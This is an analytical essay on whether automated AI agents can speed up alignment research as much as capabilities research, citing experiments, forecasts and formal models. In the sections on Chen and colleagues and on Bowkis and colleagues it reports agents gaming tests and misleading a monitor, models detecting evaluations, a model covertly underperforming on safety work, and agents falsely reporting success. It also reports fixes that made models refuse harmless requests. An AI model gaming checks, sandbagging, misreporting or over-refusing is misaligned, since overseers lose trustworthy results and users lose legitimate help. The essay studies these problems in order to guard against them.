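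In two longer runs, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The score for the 72-billion-parameter model rose from 4 after two hours to 20 after a day and 39 by the third day. The agents then made 112 more submissions over 80 hours without an accepted improvement. They did find methods that scored higher, but Chen and colleagues rejected these, mostly because the models had started refusing harmless requests. The plateau was therefore partly due to a trade-off between safety and usefulness, though the agents may also have been nearing the limit of what they could find.

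Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is the closest to how a company might use automated safety researchers. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that was used to score its work, and the audit covers only the ten failures.

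### How much the experiment says about easy problems

The results are good evidence that safety research has easy problems left and that agents can solve them. Most of the winning ideas weren't new, and the agents mainly adjusted and combined known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods were variants of one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used a standard way of training on preferences. Early contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun made easy progress in much the same way, until there were no more known ideas to borrow.

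Chen and colleagues also excluded any benchmark on which a model already scored above 90%, and among the suitable models they chose the one with the most room for improvement. This is a sensible way to test a method, but the 26% to 96% therefore can't serve as an estimate of h for safety research in general. Small open models may have had less safety training than the products of leading companies.

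The scores also seem to overstate the benefit. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 points of the winner's 6.6-point improvement. On both failures, moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought almost no measurable gain in safety. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per failure, which leaves open whether returns flatten or just diminish slowly.

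Anthropic's summary that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities is too strong. The reported method reduced the ability to follow instructions on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed because the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or tried to mislead the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents made little effort to avoid detection. A future agent that pursued a high score more persistently might manipulate the tests successfully.

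Chen and colleagues also note that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that they didn't check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The people in the comparison may not have been the strongest in the field. Failures that are new or very rare have no benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise. The most worrying failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. For that reason, Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, an important qualification missing from the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

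### Scores for ten research areas

An experiment on problems chosen for having good tests can't show how common such problems are in each field. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (Wehner, January 2026) compared the fields more broadly, by judgement instead of experiment. Wehner asked which areas of AI research would be first to progress ten times as fast as today because of AI, and rated five areas of safety and five of capabilities on seven factors.

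Each factor got a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is most favourable to automation. The scores combine Wehner's judgements with ratings from three AI models. The two factors with the most weight were feedback quality (how clearly researchers can tell whether something worked) and how far progress depends on labour instead of computation. The others were task length, the balance of routine engineering and new insight, available training data, the risk that AI systems would sabotage the work, and companies' financial incentives.

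| Research area | Field | Feedback quality | Dependence on labour | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software around agents | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Training and running efficiency | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Later-stage training | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
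| AI control (limiting harm from untrusted AI) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Algorithms for initial training | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising more capable AI) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

Capabilities averaged 6.45 and safety 5.21. The gap comes largely from feedback. If the safety areas had the same average feedback score as the capabilities areas, safety's overall average would rise to about 6.4. The strongest factor in safety's favour is that it depends less on computation, but the weight of that factor would have to more than double for safety to score higher. Removing the risk of sabotage would still leave a gap of about 0.9.

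Wehner makes clear that these are one person's judgements after about a week of work. They also cover only research on the current kind of AI model. One reader objected that capabilities research may need taste and creativity too, citing the transformer as a breakthrough that the list of areas wouldn't capture. Wehner agreed that the forecast matters less if progress comes from a different kind of system.

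Wehner deliberately left out depletion, the possibility that problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. This is the main omission for the question of returns, because the scores give some indication of how well agents can search each field but not of how much is left to find. In the two-field example, safety could have much lower reach than capabilities and still gain more. We can't put Wehner's averages into the equation to see which effect is larger, because a score of 5.21 isn't a share of solvable problems.

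Task length came out at about 5.5 in both fields. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. Shah argued that as AI systems become able to do tasks that take weeks, measuring whether a new system is better may also take weeks, unless researchers find a quicker proxy. Shah thought many areas of safety research could still proceed with tasks that take minutes or hours. Ben West, a researcher at METR, asked whether this just meant that safety has more easy problems left. Perhaps short experiments are equally informative in both fields, but capabilities researchers have already learned most of what they can from them.

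Shah replied that the claim was closer to a stronger one, that safety work itself suits shorter tasks, though perhaps not inherently. The natural way to test whether an AI system is only pretending to be safe would be to give it enough power to take over and watch what it does, which would take an extremely long time. Nobody could ever run that test, so safety researchers already rely on proxies, many of which are quick.

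If safety's advantage comes from easy problems, it will shrink as agents solve them, whereas an advantage from shorter tasks would continue with every new generation of models. But Shah's version holds only if the quick proxies are good. Chen and colleagues worry that serious failures may show up only in long tasks, so that safety researchers would face the same slow tests as everyone else.

### Why measurement may favour capabilities

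In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research.

Capabilities research has clear measures of success. When SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, came out in 2024, the best public model solved around 20% of them. By early 2026, several models solved more than 85%. An automated researcher can use a score like this to see at once whether a change helped, and developers can use it directly as a reward in training. Lermen argues that alignment research mostly lacks such measures, because properties like honesty or a willingness to accept correction are hard to define and score.

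Chen and colleagues' experiment, which came out two months later, weakens this point because they found usable benchmarks for ten failures. Lermen's second reason still applies directly to those benchmarks. A model can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem, but it can behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's output mentioned being tested in about 1% of conversations, while probes of its internal activity found signs that it had detected the test in about 29%. When Anthropic suppressed this internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

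In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. But they judged this awareness from what the model wrote, and the figures for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that most of it can be missed that way. The problem was probably small for the models in their main experiment, which were far less capable. It would grow as agents align stronger models, and it could make agents appear to have a high reach in safety when they had only found ways to pass the tests.

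Lermen's third reason is that alignment research has to answer conceptual questions, such as what it would mean for a system to be aligned, and agents can't make progress on those by raising a score.

Agents could solve some more safety problems if there were more and better benchmarks. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the pseudonymous writer frmsaul notes that companies can already buy collections of tasks for automating capabilities research, while safety has a few narrow benchmarks and nothing large or widely used. frmsaul proposes building a large safety benchmark, partly so that AI companies would compete on it. People would still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and some questions are hard to benchmark, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

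A benchmark of this kind could also reveal models that deliberately underperform. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. A model that does this only in safety research would solve fewer safety problems than it is able to, even among those that are easy and well measured.

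## What follows if the main safety problems are conceptual and hard

Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded on ten alignment failures that came with benchmarks. According to the opposing argument, the most important safety problems have no such benchmarks, so extra labour will produce little progress on them. How little depends on what makes a problem hard, because a large supply of AI agents helps with some difficulties and hardly at all with others. A problem may need an insight that few researchers would ever have, or its answers may be hard to check. Researchers may have to solve it in steps that each build on the last, or it may have several parts that are worthless unless all of them succeed.

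### How people check different kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the tools that people have for judging it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes three kinds:

- In "number-go-up" research, one agreed number shows whether the work succeeded. Training a model to predict internet text more accurately is the standard case. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is an example from safety.
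- In "normal science", researchers judge a result by further experiments or by formal rules such as those of mathematics. Experiments on what a network's internal circuits compute belong here.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs help much, so people judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. An example is the 2018 proposal to supervise AI systems by having two of them debate each other, which came before language models could hold a useful debate.

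These categories sort research by how its results can be checked. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, futurism and politics, where experts keep disagreeing.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) sorts alignment work by purpose. Empirical alignment research means running experiments towards a given aim, such as finding out which training method raises an alignment score. Conceptual alignment research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, for instance by deciding what should count as honesty in a model. Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data.

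In this scheme, designing a benchmark counts as conceptual work, even though the same people usually design the benchmark and run the experiments. So people did the conceptual work by writing the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues' agents then did empirical and direct work. Cotton-Barratt also expects companies to automate empirical alignment research without special effort, because doing so takes much the same abilities as automating capabilities research.

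In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) thinks the main bottleneck is formalisation, turning a vague worry into a precise question. Africa's example is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only to get through training. Researchers have to define it precisely enough to be confident that a test measures it. In three of the five research agendas that Africa considered, researchers say explicitly that they haven't found the right precise questions. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to improve this kind of work perhaps twofold, with no larger change for 18 months. That forecast rests mostly on conversations with researchers, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence thin.

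### The labour needed to close a gap

In Jones's law, the difficulty exponent β determines how much labour a large improvement takes. Without duplication (λ = 1), A^β is proportional to past effort S. To reach a required level of progress, a field's total effort therefore has to grow to:

S × (required A / present A)^β

The table applies this to a field with 5,000 researcher-years of past effort, the figure used for safety in the earlier examples. The totals include those 5,000.

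| Improvement needed | Total effort at β = 1 | Total effort at β = 2 | Total effort at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 10-fold | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 100-fold | 500,000 | 50 million | 5 billion |

If AI agents add 50,000 researcher-years and β is 1, safety improves 11-fold, which more than closes a tenfold gap. If β is 3, the same labour improves safety only 2.2-fold, and closing the gap would take almost 5 million researcher-years. A β of 3 isn't extreme, since the returns estimated for the US economy, 0.25 to 0.32, correspond to a β between 3 and 4 when λ is 1.

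Raising β from 1 to 3 has a much smaller effect on the return to the next researcher-year, which falls to a third. In the earlier example, safety's fortyfold advantage over capabilities per researcher-year would shrink to about thirteenfold. The optimistic and opposing arguments can therefore both be right, since a unit of labour can produce far more proportional progress in safety than in capabilities while safety still falls far short of what it needs.

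Nobody knows how much progress safety research has made or how much it needs to make, so we can't use the formula to make a forecast. The formula also assumes that every researcher-year brings some improvement, which may be false for a problem that yields nothing until someone solves it.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model, in which each doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success, fits such a problem better. If a problem has already resisted z researcher-years and might take up to y, the chance that L more will solve it is:

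ln((z + L)/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose a safety problem has taken 5,000 researcher-years so far and might take up to 5 billion in total, a million times as many. Another 50,000 would raise the total so far 11-fold. The chance of success is then the natural logarithm of 11 divided by that of a million, which is 2.4/13.8, or about 17%. That is half the 35% chance in the earlier example, where the ceiling was 5 million.

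A ceiling of 5 billion represents real ignorance better than a ceiling of 5 million. Cotton-Barratt suggests that if we don't know the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, no tenfold range should get more than about 30% of the probability. The lower ceiling gives each tenfold range 33%, while the higher one gives each 17%.

A 17% chance is surprisingly high for a problem that might take a million times the work done so far. It comes entirely from the possibility that a solution needs fairly little further work. Cotton-Barratt notes that the model fails when part of the task is known to require a minimum amount of work. Suppose that any solution takes at least 500,000 researcher-years, perhaps because it requires a new science of how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. Then another 50,000 researcher-years would have no chance of success, while reaching a total of 5 million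 would give a 25% chance. Much of the disagreement about automated safety research could be over whether such a minimum exists.

The problem may also have no solution. In the discussion under the Global Priorities Project's republication of the same essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. If that probability is one half, the 17% falls to about 9%.

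When a problem needs a rare insight, returns to research effort are low but barely diminish. If each researcher-year has a one in a million chance of producing the right idea, 50,000 researcher-years have about a 5% chance, and the next 50,000 add almost as much again. Cheap, plentiful labour is therefore well suited to such a problem.

However, this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model may keep trying similar ideas, as Chen and colleagues' agents did on sycophancy. If the agents are not capable of coming up with the right idea, more attempts will not help.

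### Several problems at once, or one after another

Suppose safety requires solving four independent problems of this kind. Even if each gets its own 50,000 researcher-years, and so has a 17% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all four is about 0.1%.

Returns also rise with effort over this range. Multiplying the effort on each problem by twelve, from 50,000 to 600,000 researcher-years, doubles its chance of being solved to about 35% and raises the chance of solving all of them sixteenfold, to about 1.5%. A very large push might therefore be worthwhile even though a moderate one achieves almost nothing.

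Assuming independence is pessimistic, because one good method for reading a model's internal activity could help with all four problems. If either all four problems get solved or none do, the chance of success goes back up to 17%. If the problems are independent but solving any one of them is enough, it is 53%.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that in most fields people add precautions and patch holes until the result is safe enough, and that safety rarely depends on a single discovery. If AI safety is like that, the four-problem example is too pessimistic. But several precautions give much less protection if they all fail for the same reason.

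Work that has to happen in order also limits the value of extra agents. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and each step needs a three-month experiment before the next can begin. The work takes two and a half years no matter how many agents join. Agents that think faster don't help either, unless they can shorten the experiments.

Plans to automate alignment research usually rely on a chain of safety assessments, in which each generation of agents helps to establish that the next is safe. Every assessment in the chain has to be right. If each one independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%.

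### Answers that are hard to check

When answers are hard to check, more labour may produce more answers without making any of them more trustworthy. Suppose agents write 10,000 proposals for solving a conceptual problem, of which 100 are right. If reviewers accept 90% of the right proposals and 10% of the wrong ones, they accept 90 right and 990 wrong, so about 8% of the accepted proposals are right.

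Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many accepted proposals, but still only 8% of those proposals would be right. If reviewers accepted only 1% of the wrong proposals, 48% of the accepted ones would be right, and if they accepted only 0.1%, 90% would be. In safety, an accepted mistake can be worse than no answer, because it may lead a company to release a system that it would otherwise have held back.

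### Why safety may be hard in these ways

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has argued that the hard parts of alignment have hardly appeared yet. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP and finally to impossible. (P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.)

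If alignment only required training away bad behaviour that researchers can easily detect, Hubinger would place it at the steam engine level or below and expect people to succeed. The ten failures in Chen and colleagues' experiment are largely of this kind, so their results do little to challenge the argument. Hubinger still considers the Apollo level quite possible, for three reasons:

- People can correct a model when they can read its output and see what is wrong. With a system much more capable than its reviewers, they may miss the problem and have no correct answer to compare against. In late 2025 Hubinger thought models had not yet reached that point.
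- A model can behave well wherever people check it, but for reasons that fail elsewhere. Researchers have seen this happen, but mostly in models that wrote out their misaligned reasoning in plain text.
- Training a model to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a profitable business, rewards gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20% to 25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. It remained the greatest worry in 2025, when companies had done little such training.

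Hubinger has become less worried about one other danger, that the first stage of training alone would produce catastrophic misalignment. Hubinger's estimate of that chance fell from 5–10% to 1–5% as larger models failed to show the problem. Revising the estimate in response to evidence makes Hubinger's argument more credible, but the argument mainly shows that existing evidence doesn't rule out a hard problem, without showing that the problem is hard.

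*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* converts Olah's scale into researcher-years, using rough estimates made with AI models. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years over two centuries. The Apollo programme, together with the rocketry it built on, took about 3.5 million. Adding 50,000 researcher-years to AI safety's starting total of 5,000 would take it past the steam engine total but to less than 2% of the Apollo total.

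P versus NP has taken only about 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years, so the top of the scale reflects the need for a new idea more than the amount of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* places alignment somewhere between steam engines and Apollo, and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Its central estimate of effort so far is about 10,000 researcher-years. If that share is measured in labour, another 40,000 to 90,000 researcher-years would finish the work, which is close to the amounts of automated labour in the earlier examples. But a hidden conceptual problem would make the 10% to 20% guess unreliable.

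*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes Hubinger's confidence that people would succeed even at the lower end of the scale. It argues that they may fail unless governments and AI developers start to take the risk of extinction more seriously.

Hubinger supports using AI to do most of the work on the hard problems, but thinks people need to work on them too, because they have to align the automated researchers first and can't judge progress on a problem they have never studied.

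Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while AI is rapidly improving. That can work only if someone can recognise the solution.

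### Errors that automated research could hide

Before deploying a new system, a company needs an overall estimate of the chance that the system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this kind of safety assessment could be convincing but mistaken. Two parts of the estimate are especially hard to check.

One is deciding how much proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, reveal about the real risk.

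The other is combining evidence that may share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a system is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the starting chance of danger is 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and all ten papers are worthless, the chance of danger is about 5%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%, so labour that keeps adding the same kind of evidence soon stops reducing the risk.

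Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in automated research would be harder to spot. Training agents on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Copies of the same model share blind spots, and reviewers have more research to read. Eventually, some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

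Science has often recovered from shared errors through further testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. AI safety may not be able to recover this way, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

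Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that current agents produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The tests show that agents will misreport their work, but they can't measure how often errors go unnoticed in safety research. The claim that automated research would contain more hidden errors than human research is plausible but untested.

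### Whether automated experiments can improve the checking

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual alignment research is important and hard to judge, but expects automated empirical research to make it easier. The argument has three steps:

1. Companies can probably automate empirical alignment research, because people are fairly good at judging it. There is also a strong commercial reason to automate similar work in biology, physics and capabilities research.
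2. Much of that labour can go into better ways of judging AI research. Agents can test methods for splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, study how models behave on tasks harder than those they trained on, and examine models' internal activity.
3. With better methods, people can find out which AI systems to trust with conceptual research that they can't check directly.

Carlsmith aims for an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This is much less demanding than aligning a superintelligence, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it won't require major conceptual advances. In the reviewing example, if experiments cut the share of wrong proposals that get accepted from 10% to 1%, each accepted proposal would be about six times as likely to be right. Labour could therefore be more useful for checking solutions than for proposing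 them.

The third step is the least certain. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge a new string theory paper, even if someone divided the task into small parts and AI systems debated the issues in front of them. Human experts might be similarly unable to judge research done by advanced AI.

Testing how models handle harder tasks has a similar weakness. Researchers can train a model on easy physics problems and test it on moderately difficult ones to help predict how it will do on very hard ones. But a model that has learned to give answers that look right to people will do well on the easy and moderate problems, because people can tell which answers to those are right. It may fail on the very hard problems, where people can't tell. People also can't confirm an AI system's report that nothing is missing, though they can often confirm a flaw it points out.

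Capabilities researchers face some of the same difficulties, since their agents also flatter them and cheat on tests. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to work on these shared difficulties. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* grants that the need for conceptual breakthroughs may hold back safety more than capabilities, but argues that safety research isn't drastically different from other research. However, a mistake in capabilities research usually shows up when a product fails, and the company can try again.

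### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 add

In November 2026, AI systems proved two famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. These proofs are the best evidence so far on whether automated labour can produce rare insights.

One is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The determinant and the permanent are two formulas that turn a square grid of numbers into a single number, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no comparably quick sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

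According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, mathematicians had not proved in more than forty years that computing the permanent of a grid with m rows needs more than roughly m² × log m operations. Claude proved that the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of m. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), an internal research version of the model found the result and wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

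OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, using some of the same ideas but different key steps. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

The other is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Claude a few days earlier. Alpöge guided the approach. The first version of the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

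These results greatly weaken the argument that agents can only adjust and combine known methods. That fairly described most of what Chen and colleagues' agents did, but it doesn't fit the VP ≠ VNP result. The proofs also show progress near the hard end of Olah's scale. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* had named the permanent versus determinant question as one of two promising ways to attack P versus NP. P versus NP is still open, and 张 reports that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade told reporters it will need new methods.

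But mathematics has an unusually good way of checking answers. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. In the reviewing example, this brings the share of wrong proposals accepted close to zero, so a company can generate and discard any number of failed attempts. Agents working on a conceptual safety problem have no such check to guide their search.

The proofs also show that people can sometimes rely on work they couldn't review directly. Nobody could read 17 million lines of proof, yet people have good reason to trust the result. This qualifies a common view about oversight. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment was still on "easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet, but in parts of mathematics they now are.

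They can do so because mathematicians had already stated the question precisely. As 新智元 points out, Lean can't check whether the theorem written in its code is the one people meant. For VP ≠ VNP, people can check this by comparing the formal statement with definitions that specialists have used since 1979. A statement such as "this system will not deceive its developers" has no accepted definition to compare against, so an agent could prove a theorem about deception that doesn't answer the question people meant to ask.

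The need for a rare insight is therefore a much weaker reason for pessimism than it was in early 2026. Labour can still achieve only so much when researchers must solve problems in order, or when the problems must all have solutions. But agents can at least confirm that they have finished a step if a proof or experiment can check it. The main remaining doubt is whether anyone can check the answers to the conceptual problems.

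### Making conceptual problems measurable

Researchers have already turned some conceptual problems into experimental ones. Carlsmith's examples are deceptive alignment and methods for supervising more capable systems, which began as theory and became partly testable as models improved. Hubinger favours building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. Because they know the flaw in advance, they can check whether a detection method finds it. A method that passes this test might still miss a flaw that arises naturally and looks different.

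Africa thinks new ways of checking claims about alignment would speed up conceptual work more than anything else. For instance, a tool might take a proposed definition of deception and quickly derive predictions to test on real models. Agents could then try many definitions and discard those whose predictions fail, much as they discard failed proofs.

Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research, which AI developers could then train models to do well on. But people may be better at reasoning about how to align a system than at measuring whether they have succeeded. In that case, optimising for the best available measure could give a worse result than following their best judgement. Bowkis and colleagues add that once agents start designing the measures, a hidden flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that relies on it.

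Some of the disagreement can be tested now. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of finished research projects they haven't seen, and comparing how the agents continue the work with what human researchers did. They also propose asking non-experts to judge, with help from AI, work that experts can already grade. If the non-experts came close to the experts' judgements, that would support Carlsmith's hope that people can learn to evaluate research beyond their own ability. If AI help made them more confident but no more accurate, extra agents would mostly add proposals that nobody could evaluate.

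## How much labour safety can absorb, and what share it needs

A field gains from extra agents only if it has useful work for all of them at once. In the earlier examples, all 50,000 added researcher-years counted as useful work, apart from some loss to duplication. A field could waste most of that labour if its researchers don't know how to divide up its problems. The share of labour that safety needs therefore depends partly on how much it can absorb.

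### A ceiling on useful labour

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that every field has a limit of this kind at any given time. While a second factory can always double output by copying the first, a research team that repeats another team's work adds almost nothing, because the results are already known.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and recombine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. Useful effort is then the smaller of the labour available and the labour this technology can put to use.

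Duplication of effort in Jones's law is a milder limit than Trammell's, because enough labour can still achieve any speed of progress. Under Trammell's limit, labour above the ceiling adds nothing until the ceiling rises. For instance, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting them test many changes at once.

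If AI agents do all the research, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the labour and computation going into research. The standard models then hold, and progress can keep accelerating if returns are high enough.
- The ceiling rises faster than technology as a whole but more slowly than research inputs. Progress still explodes, but later.
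- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Researchers have barely studied which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

The limit on useful labour could well be lower in safety than in capabilities. Capabilities researchers can split the training of a model among teams working on data, optimisers and chip code, then run one test to see whether the parts work together. Safety researchers agree on few subproblems beyond the failures that already have benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues also say that human judgement is systematically flawed when it comes to steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough.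 So finding a good way to divide the labour in safety is partly a conceptual problem too.

Suppose each field gets 50,000 researcher-years but safety can use only 5,000 of them. With 5,000 researcher-years of past effort and an r of 1, safety improves 2-fold instead of 11-fold. Capabilities uses everything it gets and still improves 1.25-fold. Safety's percentage gain is four times that of capabilities instead of forty times. Safety also needs an r of at least 0.32 to match capabilities, up from 0.09.

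Automated safety research has so far absorbed very little labour. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues used at most 2,400 agent-hours across all ten failures. If each agent-hour replaced an hour of a person's work, that would be little more than one researcher-year. Absorbing 50,000 researcher-years this way would take about 400,000 problems of the same size. Harder problems would each absorb more, but nobody has a list of even a few hundred that are ready for agents.

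### When some tasks still need people

People themselves can be the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives how much research a field can do with unlimited AI labour if some of its tasks still need people:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that agents can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task can substitute for missing work on another. When σ is 0, no such substitution is possible. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

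If σ is 0.5 and agents can do 90% of the tasks in capabilities research, unlimited agents make the field at most 100 times as productive as its human staff alone. With the same σ, if agents can do only half the tasks in safety research, the limit there is 4 times. A safety field of 1,000 people could then do at most 4,000 people's worth of research, however much computing power a company gave it.

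These values of α are invented, and nobody has measured σ for either field. But the values show that a moderate difference in the share of automated tasks can make a very large difference to how much a field gains. Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

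### Whether alignment researchers add up

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, has argued that people in the field don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's experience, a newcomer with the vision to lead research usually starts work in a new direction. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early figure in the field, and Christiano didn't help each other, and later arrivals didn't speed up either one. Good assistants might make one such leader about twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue the same direction, but none worked.

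Soares illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader began, no matter how many others join.

One reply is that research times vary. If each approach has the same chance of succeeding every year, with an average wait of 30 years, then the first of ten independent approaches succeeds after 3 years on average, the same speedup as perfect teamwork. Another commenter noted that extra people help much less if every approach also needs some minimum time.

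Suppose each researcher pursues a different approach, and each approach takes at least 5 years plus a random wait that averages 25. The first success then takes 30 years on average with one researcher, 7.5 with ten, 5.25 with a hundred and just over 5 with a thousand. Working separately is therefore a very good use of the first few dozen researchers but a poor use of the next thousand, who would save little time.

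Other replies were that failed approaches save later researchers from repeating them, and that the alignment community rewards people for inventing their own frameworks rather than building on others'. Academic journals do more to encourage building on existing work. Soares's account is also one person's experience of a small field, and few complex projects of any kind finish four times faster with four times the staff.

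Automation could shorten the 30 years if most of that time is spent thinking. An agent that thinks 20 times as fast as a person would do 30 years of thinking in a year and a half. But splitting the work among many agents helps only if they explore different approaches, and copies of the same model often don't.

### Coordinating copies of the same model

Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. They presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Moving from human to automated research could therefore bring a large, one-time increase in how much labour a field can use productively.

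Current agents coordinate much worse than this suggests. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that tried to improve a piece of software while sharing their notes and results. Two of them chose the same next step because one had read the shared log before the other submitted its work. One agent then posted a note claiming that direction so its teammates would avoid it, but the agents duplicated work again. They could see what others had finished but could not reliably see what others were about to try.

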